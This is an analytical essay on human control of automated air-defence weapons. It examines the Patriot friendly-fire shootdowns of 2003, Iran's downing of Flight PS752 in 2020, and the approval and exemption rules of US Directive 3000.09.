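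Once a track counts as hostile, the Patriot system in semi-automatic mode fires only if the operator authorises the engagement (approval control). In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it (veto control). In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then followed the system for more than 35 years.

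A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s. Safeguard's designers intended it to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit and commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. Hawley took part in early studies that found the logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army therefore told crews in its first instructions not to use the automatic mode.

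That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley heard several reports from that war of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system afterwards. It had some reason to doubt it, because a Patriot battery had failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long.

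### Who could authorise fire

The Army owned the American Patriot batteries, but the Air Force controlled when they could fire. The table combines the British inquiry's account of the command structure, Hawley's description of the battalion, and MIT OpenCourseWare slides (2004) on the crew's duties.

| Level | Role in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Battery crew | A tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides on engagements, and an assistant fires |
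| Battalion | A tactical director coordinates several batteries and gives them orders |
| Air Force controlling authority | Grants engagement authority |
| Air operations centre in Saudi Arabia | Coordinates the airspace and has tactical control of all air defence |
| Headquarters in Qatar | Commands the whole war |

A separate land headquarters in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's air defence units, so the people who planned aircraft routes and the people who positioned the batteries answered to different commanders, both under the headquarters in Qatar.

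Much of the authority to fire at missiles had moved down to the battalion and its crews. The rules of self-defence let a crew fire at an anti-radiation missile without asking anyone, and the battalion could engage ballistic missiles without separate Air Force approval for each one. Both permissions depended on how the computer had classified the target.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew on watch for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF challenge got no response, and the crew fired in self-defence. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

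The classification error began with the Patriot's stored criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The aircraft's IFF was also faulty. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no problem. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit display might not have shown. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew would have needed to know that it had failed to use them.

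Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the battery had not loaded them, which the board counted as a contributory factor. However, if the whole IFF set had lost power, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If each approval took 15 seconds, the illustrative figure used earlier for warships, they could have consulted several levels of command in that time. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board described the battery as operating autonomously, meaning largely apart from its headquarters. It thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

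The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training has some justification, because a crew that waits too long to fire at a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and possibly be killed. The justification is weaker when the enemy has few such missiles and many friendly aircraft are flying.

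American investigators reached a narrower conclusion. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. They found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes because they did not stop a crew shooting down a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

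Early press reports suggested that the Tornado had missed a zone set aside for returning aircraft. The board found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights. The board added that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

### The F-16

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt, according to the US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

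Each side had misidentified the other. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Patriot's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If so, nobody at the battery gave an order or was in a position to use the veto on which the automatic mode depends. The Army's statement and the Defense Science Board's summary contain no timeline or details of the IFF exchange. A radar lock warns a pilot that a missile may follow within seconds, so the pilot has little time to find out whose radar it is.

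It is unclear why the battery did not fire first. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which prevented automatic launches. This may have saved the F-16's pilot if the order had already reached the battery.

*Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars had locked on to friendly aircraft often enough to make pilots afraid of them. One of these pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, named avoiding Patriot missiles among his top concerns in his last email home, according to UPI (2003).

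### The F/A-18

On 2 April White was one of two F/A-18 pilots flying south after a bombing mission over Baghdad. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reconstructed what happened. An E-3 radar aircraft was tracking both jets and reporting them as friendly. A Patriot battalion near Karbala also tracked them, but labelled them as unknown and did not link its tracks to those of the E-3. The Patriot system then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area the battalion was defending. An operator who had not examined the track information ordered the batteries to switch to "operate", and a few seconds later the system fired automatically and killed White.

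According to Hawley, commanders kept the launchers on standby because they wanted a second look before every shot, but the batteries' computers were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When the alarm came, the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but because the computers were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready engaged the track.

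The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different version from a summary by Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, in which the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. The account by Hawley and CNA is more convincing because both analysts describe the same sequence and the account explains how the system turned the order into a shot. A short public summary could easily have misdescribed an order that led to a launch as an order to launch. But both analysts may have relied on the same military investigations, and the Army's inquiry reports were classified, so outsiders cannot determine the exact wording of the order.

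The accounts also differ on what the computer detected. According to CNA, it detected the jet but misclassified it. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and believes that there was no object where the computer showed a missile. The interceptor was a new type, the PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the target and destroys the target by hitting it. In Hawley's account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18 nearby. IFF would have been little help in that case, because a false track has no transponder to reply to an IFF signal.

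Interference would also explain why several crews made the same mistake. According to the Post, a second battery detected the supposed missile seconds after the first, and the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". *Machine Failing* describes how Patriot radars placed close together could generate false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft, so the second battery's report may have come from the same fault. In the Vincennes case, Rear Admiral Less's approval had been weak protection for a similar reason, because it relied on the same operator's reading.

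The standby arrangement failed because it controlled only whether the launchers were ready, and did not require anyone to approve firing at a particular track. Once a launcher was ready, the computer could fire at anything it had already classified as a ballistic missile. To add a second check, the director would have had to examine the track before taking the launchers off standby, while remembering which mode every battery was in.

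An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command later decided against any discipline.

### What the Army already knew

Between August 2003 and June 2004, the Defense Science Board studied Patriot's record. It rated the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, counting eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It also identified three shortfalls related to the friendly-fire incidents.

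The first was identification. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board remained "puzzled" that nobody had found the money and determination to fix it. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights during the war, and about 60 Patriot fire units were deployed. The Board therefore estimated that the units could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could cause a tragedy.

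The second shortfall was the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. The Board found that the links and software needed for Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft to exchange and match their tracks were "simply not there", although military planners tended to assume that this happened routinely. It also found that a battery on the battlefield could be very much alone.

Finally, the Board criticised how crews used the system. The procedure was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, and the Board estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

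Most of these problems had appeared before. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had already exposed communications problems in distinguishing friend from foe. According to an Army briefing quoted in the same article, exercises in the region had shown that too few aircraft could be positively identified. So many radars had challenged the aircraft that their transponders became overloaded.

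In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had also shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and information about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. *Machine Failing* quotes a similar finding by the analyst Paul Scharre on the error that led to the Tornado's destruction, mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

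In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about the course it had chosen after the Gulf War. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) published a later version in *The Human Side of Automation*. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the original paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley has a stake in this claim, and concedes that researchers can predict the kinds of error that automation will produce much better than their number or timing. But Coyle and the Defense Science Board, who had no such stake, also found that the warnings were old.

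Several things kept the Army from acting on them. The Army had great confidence in the system after its success against the Scuds, and developers kept looking for technical fixes for unreliable classification instead of telling crews about its limits. The Pentagon's procurement process also made late changes hard. Engineers set the requirements, then built the system, and ordinary crews tried it only near the end, when a redesign would have been expensive. *Machine Failing* cites government auditors who had found that the Army pressed ahead with production in earlier rounds of Patriot's development despite major problems in tests.

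Training made matters worse. The Army's investigators criticised it for emphasising drills over judgement, and considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at batteries and battalions. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a machine for long periods and then taking over suddenly, and that a crew without enough training leaves the system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

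Experts disagree about how much difference better crews could have made. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer, so the computer itself needed to be redesigned. This may be true of the false track near Karbala, though the operator there did not look at the information available. It fits the Tornado less well, because the British board thought that either a short delay or a better picture of the airspace might have saved the aircraft. Neither requires a redesigned computer, since crews can be trained to wait and an army can hold back a battery until its radios arrive.

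### What changed, and whether it worked

The quickest change was to engagement authority. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation for each shot. The batteries did not fire again in that war and shot down no more aircraft, but this is little evidence of the rule's merits. No more ballistic missiles came either, and Hawley points out that their flight is often too short for such a request. The rule prevented friendly fire largely by keeping Patriot from being used. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

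The Army then replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Keeping launchers on standby had been meant to serve the same purpose, but under Weapon Safe an order to get ready can no longer serve as consent to fire. The Army also gave battalions satellite radios to reach higher headquarters, and changed the software to classify objects better and match tracks from different sensors. The Royal Air Force's reviewing commander recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

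Training changed less. Instructors added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classification. Hawley's team also worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate a course that gave trainees repeated practice on difficult cases under expert instructors. The results were good, and units could then acquire the extra equipment, but the Army did not reorganise its training around the method. Courses became only slightly longer, and routine transfers kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

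Later tests suggest that the reforms, which included new software and a few new lessons, were only partly successful. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, concluded from a trial around 2010 that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when crews faced situations they had not rehearsed. These tests did not measure how often crews would shoot down friendly aircraft in combat, where the Air Force's extra approval might catch some mistakes.

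### Automatic fire against ballistic missiles

Nobody in 2003 had a good reason to let Patriot fire automatically at aircraft, but there was a good reason to let it fire at ballistic missiles. If air resistance is ignored, a missile launched at 45 degrees stays in the air for

T = √(2R/g)

where R is its range and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 150 kilometres this gives about 175 seconds. The radar sees the missile for only part of that time, and the interceptor needs some of the rest to reach it. In 2003 commanders also wanted to destroy missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads, which left less time still.

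Suppose one minute remains for human decisions and an officer needs 15 seconds to check each track. The officer can approve only four engagements, so in a raid of ten missiles, six would not be engaged. Hawley, despite his criticisms, considers a high level of automation necessary against such a mass attack. He warns that operators who distrust the machine can also cause a defeat by interfering too much.

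When missiles arrive one at a time, a minute is enough time for a proper check. Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles averaged about one every three days, but commanders could not have known that no large raid would follow. They had to choose a setting for the large raid they feared, and they kept it through weeks of mostly friendly air traffic.

Patriot was permitted to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but the computer applied this permission to anything it classified as a ballistic missile. The restriction therefore protected aircraft only if the computer classified them correctly, which it did not do reliably. Patriot's lack of a role against aircraft probably made this problem worse. Crews still had to recognise aircraft to avoid firing on them, but the Army briefing quoted by Government Executive noted that control officers had trained mainly on ballistic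 missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

Narrower permission was technically possible, as Aegis crews could already attach conditions to each automatic rule. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. Patriot's commanders could also have required semi-automatic mode whenever a battery had lost its data links or there was no warning of a large raid. This would have slowed the response to a surprise attack, but the crew would have had to approve each track as a target before the battery fired at it.

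Patriot can still engage targets under set conditions without a person triggering each shot, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Weapon Safe lets crews withhold permission to fire automatically until they need it. In a mass attack they may have to grant it within seconds, so commanders must decide beforehand who may do so and what evidence of such an attack is enough.

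## The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020

Early on 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, and all 176 people on board died. The unit's operator was under orders not to fire without specific approval from higher command, much like the order the US Air Force gave the Army's Patriot batteries in 2003. By Iran's account, he reported the target, got no answer, and fired 20 seconds after reporting it.

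Most of what outsiders know about those seconds comes from Iran, which alone had access to the operator and the unit's recordings. Iranian investigators described the sequence in the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) and in a final report that came out on 17 March 2021, according to *Accident with an aircraft of the type Boeing 737 outside Teheran, Iran* (2023), a notice from the Swedish accident authority, SHK. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, had a team of civil servants check the Iranian account against videos, expert advice and secret intelligence, and published their findings in *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Both governments had a stake in the result, and the Canadian team questioned no witnesses in Iran.

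### The unit and its orders

At about 02:00 Tehran time, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American forces, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected a counterstrike, and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from the regular army, had moved extra missile units into position around the capital. One unit reached Bidkaneh, west of Tehran, around midnight, according to Janes' *IRGC admits shooting down Ukrainian airliner*.

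The unit was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own search radar, tracking radar and missiles. It can hit targets 12 to 16 kilometres away and up to 6 kilometres high, and it needs a crew of three or four. Experts told the Canadian team that the system cannot easily distinguish an airliner from a cruise missile by itself, so armed forces usually connect it to a command network that tracks civilian air traffic.

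Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, later said that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire" and that the air defence network had warned all units several times of incoming cruise missiles. An operator who had heard those warnings was already expecting a cruise missile when he mistook the airliner for one.

Even at this level of alert, an operator had to contact a coordination centre to verify a target and receive the order to fire. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran, an operator who could not reach the centre and received no order was not authorised to fire.

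The Government of Canada's team thought that Iran had probably delegated engagement authority to a lower level than usual, as most armed forces do when they expect an attack, but was very unlikely to have delegated it to the operator. The team knew of nothing that contradicted Iran's claim that the operator had not been given permission to fire. This does not confirm the claim, because senior officers had an obvious interest in making it.

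### From detection to the second missile

The times below are in Tehran time and follow the final report, which moved some of the 2020 figures by two or three seconds.

| Time | Event, by Iran's account | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|---|
| 04:54 | The unit moves 100 metres and loses its alignment with north | |
| 05:55 | Flight 752 receives clearance to start its engines, after a check with the military | |
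| 06:07 | The unit switches from standby to operation | |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off, almost an hour late | |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the aircraft | 0 |
| 06:14:19 | He reports it, but the message does not reach the centre | 23 |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile | 43 |
| 06:14:56 | The missile detonates near the aircraft | 60 |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile | 73 |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground | 267 |

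A Tor-M1 shows directions relative to north, which its crew must set, so the alignment error rotated every target on the operator's screen by the same angle. Iran first put the error at 107 degrees and later at 105. At 107 degrees, the error changed the airliner's bearing from the unit from 143 degrees (southeast, where the airport lies) to 250 degrees, roughly the direction of Iraq. It changed the airliner's course from 309 degrees, to the northwest, to 56 degrees, towards Tehran. Janes (2020) noted that the 2020 report gave this false course as 52 degrees in its text but 56 on its map.

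Rotation does not change a target's height or speed, and the airliner was climbing normally, unlike an incoming cruise missile. The Canadian team could not establish how precisely this unit displayed altitude, so the operator may not have seen the climb clearly. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF sets often use a different radio band from civilian transponders and may get no reply from them. The Tor-M1 also has a camera that might have picked up the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark, but nobody outside Iran knows whether the crew used it.

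From about 04:00, airliners at Tehran's international airport needed military approval to start their engines, a rule meant to stop air defence units from mistaking civilian flights for attackers. The military cleared Flight 752 about 20 minutes before the first missile. Iran has never shown whether anyone passed this information to the unit. If someone had sent it at 05:55, the link would have had to work only once in the next 18 minutes, whereas the rule requiring approval to fire needed it to work within a particular 20 seconds.

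Hajizadeh said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's own timeline shows 43 seconds between detection and launch, although the operator may have spent many of them working out what the target was. He also had chances to reconsider after the first launch. The Tor-M1 guides its missile by radio all the way to the target, and experts told the Canadian team that an operator can probably prevent a hit by cutting off the guidance. The first missile flew for 17 seconds, and the operator fired again 13 seconds after that, when he saw that the target was still flying.

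### What the Canadian team accepted and doubted

The Government of Canada's team agreed with Iran that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the attack. It also considered a misalignment of about 105 degrees possible and consistent with the weapon's design. The best independent evidence is security camera footage of two missiles launching about 30 seconds apart.

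The team was more sceptical about the account of how the misalignment arose. A Tor-M1 does not normally need realigning after driving 100 metres under its own power, but it may lose its orientation if its crew switches it off, moves it on a trailer and restarts it. The error could therefore date from the unit's arrival at midnight. The team had no evidence that this had happened, but if it had, the unit would have been misaligned for six hours instead of 78 minutes.

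Iran's statement that the unit was on standby until 06:07 also seemed implausible to the Canadian team, because air defences were at their highest alert. The news outlet FlightGlobal noted that four other flights took off after the unit moved and before Flight 752, and that nobody fired at them. If the radar was on, all four should have seemed to come from the direction of Iraq. The team concluded that the operator had very likely called his superiors about such flights, and that they had missed several chances to notice the error and take the unit out of action.

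No record of these earlier calls has become public, so this conclusion rests on what the procedure required and on doubt about the standby claim. If the calls took place, the approval rule had worked four times that morning before it failed on the fifth. If Iran is right and the radar was off, Flight 752 may have been the first departure the operator saw, seven minutes after he switched to operation. Neither he nor his superiors would then have had earlier tracks to compare it with. That version reflects almost as badly on his commanders, because they would have put a unit into action beside an international airport without checking which way it was facing.

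The account of the failed message is just as uncertain. The centre's recordings contain no report from the operator, which could mean that the link failed or that the operator never called. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was jammed or overloaded. Tehran's military prosecutor found no solid evidence of jamming or a cyberattack, and the Canadian team considered overload the likelier cause if there was an outage at all. The team noted that other units should have had the same trouble, but Iran had not reported any.

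Overload is a particular problem for an approval rule because the link is most likely to fail when the most units need it. If one officer at the centre takes 15 seconds to deal with each call and eight units report targets at the same moment, the last unit waits two minutes for an answer, which is too late even if the radios work perfectly.

Iran's final report contained almost nothing about the rest of the chain of command. Two paragraphs of its more than 145 pages dealt with causes and contributing factors, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceWar. The investigators treated military decisions as outside their task and did not explain what the vehicle's commander was doing, who supervised the unit, or whether the centre had a second means of contact. The Canadian team had information it could not confirm that the operator may have been a trainer on the system. If so, a lack of basic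 instruction is unlikely to explain what he did. Iran's military prosecutor had indicted ten people by the time the Canadians reported in June 2021, but Iran had not published their names or the evidence, so the indictments did not clarify who could authorise what.

### The decision to leave the airspace open

Senior officials could have closed the airspace over Tehran, which would have protected airliners without relying on the operator. Before Flight 752 left that morning, 21 flights landed at the international airport and nine took off. The Government of Canada's team judged that Iran's Supreme Council for National Security, in which military and civilian leaders meet, very likely had the final say on whether to close the airspace.

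Iran's military had assessed the risk of misidentification beforehand as very high for flights crossing the border with Iraq, high on four air routes in the west, and low for departures from Tehran. Controllers stopped using the western routes at about 05:15, some three hours after the missile attack. The only precaution around Tehran was the military clearance before take-off, and Iran did not warn airlines. The United States had barred its airlines from Iranian airspace at 03:40, citing the danger of misidentification, but that notice did not go to the Ukrainian airline.

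Iran defended its decision to keep its airspace open by pointing to its record of managing civilian flights safely during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. It also said it would have stopped departures "in the event of a conflict", but Hajizadeh described that morning as a "war situation". The Canadian team's criticism is convincing because an American strike could have come at any time and from several directions, and Iran had put missile units on high alert under the departure routes. Closing the airspace before 02:00 might have given away the attack on the bases, but that reason had ceased to apply four hours before Flight 752 took off.

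The Iranian military later reviewed its assessment, included the operator's errors, and still concluded that the flight had been safe to depart. It seems to have reasoned that several precautions would all have to fail together. But the precautions were not independent, because a single communications fault could both keep the clearance information from reaching the unit and prevent the unit from contacting its superiors for the required approval.

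### What a crew should do when no answer comes

An approval rule must cover what happens if no answer comes in time. How long a Tor-M1 crew might be able to wait can be estimated for a cruise missile flying straight at the unit at 250 metres per second. If the unit's own missile averages 700 metres per second and must intercept the target between 12 and 3 kilometres away, the crew can usefully launch from when the target is about 16 kilometres away until it is about 4 kilometres away, a window of 49 seconds. Keeping 30 seconds in reserve for a second shot leaves only 19 seconds to wait for an answer. The operator at Bidkaneh waited 20 seconds, so his decision not to wait longer would have been somewhat reasonable against a real missile.

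Whether to fire at the end of the wait depends on how sure the crew is and what each mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that the target is a missile, M the number of people it would kill if it got through, and A the number aboard if it is an airliner. If every shot hits, holding fire costs qM lives on average and firing costs (1 − q)A. Firing is the better choice only when

q > A/(A + M)

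With 176 people on the airliner and a missile that would kill 20, the crew should be at least 90 per cent sure that the target is a missile before firing. If the missile would kill 1,000, the threshold falls to 15 per cent. No operator makes this calculation under attack, and it leaves out the military value of whatever the missile might destroy. But it explains why the rule required the operator to refer the question to the centre, which, according to Iran's account, had access to civilian radar and flight plans. The operator had only one screen, and an error on it made him more confident than he should have been.

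Holding fire on 8 January would have saved 176 people and let no attack through, since the Americans did not strike back that night, but commanders could not have known this in advance. In a real attack, a unit that held fire might have let a missile reach a base or a city, and its crew might have died too, because attackers usually try to destroy air defences first.

Jamming makes the objection more serious. If units must always hold fire when they lose contact, an enemy who can block the radio link can stop every unit that depends on it from firing. For this reason, American units that lose contact may still act under their earlier orders and in self-defence. But this more permissive default also carries risks, since the poorly connected Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 was following rules of that kind. Designers of drones that can continue an attack after losing their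 link face a similar choice.

Commanders could meet part of the objection by letting a cut-off unit fire only at something flying directly at it. When detected, Flight 752 was on a course 14 degrees away from the unit, and the rotated display preserved that difference. Had the aircraft been 12 kilometres away and kept straight on, it would have passed nearly 3 kilometres to one side. This condition would not be enough alone, because a crew might overlook such an angle under stress and a cruise missile can turn. Commanders could add limits on height and climb, which an error in north alignment does not distort. A rule that protected the airport's departure lanes would have failed, because the operator's screen showed the airliner elsewhere.

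Crews also need to know before a target appears whether they are cut off. Regular test calls, with a second radio on a separate network, would reveal a dead link while commanders still had time to repair it, stand the unit down or stop departures. Stopping departures would make the most difference, because few unknown aircraft over a closed airport are likely to be airliners and commanders can more safely let an isolated crew defend itself. Iran kept the airport open and relied on the stricter rule, but nothing in the vehicle physically prevented the operator from breaking it.

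## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons and its exemption for time-critical defence

Iran's order to its operator applied at the moment of firing, whereas the United States' Directive 3000.09 applies much earlier, when officials decide whether to develop an automated weapon and whether to give it to troops. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It requires some of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons, but exempts defensive systems that must react to an attack within seconds. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

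### How the directive classifies weapons

The categories depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects targets by itself once someone has activated it. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the current definition uses "an operator" where the 2012 edition used "a human operator". The meaning is the same, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

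An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets the operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is veto control, but the directive sets no minimum time for using the veto, so a gun whose crew has six seconds to intervene belongs to the same category as one whose crew has a minute.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and track objects, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home in on the target. This is close to approval control, except that the operator may select a whole group at once. The group must be specific, such as a single formation of enemy tanks, because "any tank of this model" is too broad.

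Some missiles search for their target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. These procedures can work only if the chosen target exists. According to Hawley, it did not exist in 2003, when a Patriot interceptor locked on to Lieutenant White's F/A-18.

### What counts as human judgement

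Weapons in all these categories must allow the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary does not define the phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander can exercise this judgement beforehand by choosing the area, time and kind of target and then switching on an automatic mode.

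Pentagon officials have sometimes described the directive as if it required a human to approve every engagement. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called him "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official may have been describing current practice, but the directive contains no such rule, and its category for weapons that select targets by themselves would make little sense if it did. An officer who believes that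 a person must approve every shot may not plan for the automatic mode, and then has to set its limits in a hurry when an attack comes.

The directive also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or get further instructions. Its controls must show what the operator has to do, what the machine will do and what state the system is in, and must provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a display might have saved White by warning the Patriot director that an order to get the launchers ready would also let them fire.

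Rules of engagement and local commanders' orders determine which rank may switch on an automatic mode in the field, but the directive requires combatant commanders, who run American operations in each part of the world, to use a weapon in the way officials approved. They need senior approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

### The senior review

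The military service that wants an autonomous weapon makes the initial decision about whether the rules require a review, and submits the weapon for one if they do. It can ask for advice from a working group with members from the Pentagon's policy, research, acquisition, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. If the service concludes that an exemption applies, it is supposed to document that conclusion before development and again before fielding.

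A weapon that needs the review goes through it twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Formal development starts fairly late (in smaller programmes, only after the preliminary design review), so engineers may have done much of the design before any of these officials sees it. Fielding covers every route into operational use, including when troops take prototypes on operations.

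| Subject | What the officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, procedures and training let them exercise it |
| Time and area | The weapon stops or seeks further input if it cannot keep within the intended limits | No separate item |
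| Bystanders and other non-targets | The design and the plan for its use take account of the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring of changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and enemy action, and engineers can correct the software quickly |
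| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand |
| Artificial intelligence | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's ethical principles | Its use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The list contains no numbers, and the directive sets no maximum rate of error, although the research under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive requires services to minimise failures, which it explains as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The three officials therefore decide how much risk to friendly forces and civilians a weapon's usefulness can justify. If a service later substantially changes an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, the weapon must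 go through both reviews again.

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review at the request of any one of the four officials who conduct it. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. An under secretary who cannot persuade a colleague to approve a weapon could ask for a waiver instead. Under a waiver, senior officials outside the service do not verify that the service has tested the weapon, checked its legality and trained its operators. Other parts of the directive still require the service to do these things.

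### What the exemption covers

A defensive weapon escapes the senior review as a response to "time-critical or saturation attacks" if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement.
- It selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment as opposed to people.
- Its purpose is local defence, to intercept an attack that is time-critical or meant to saturate the defence.
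- It protects either a fixed installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

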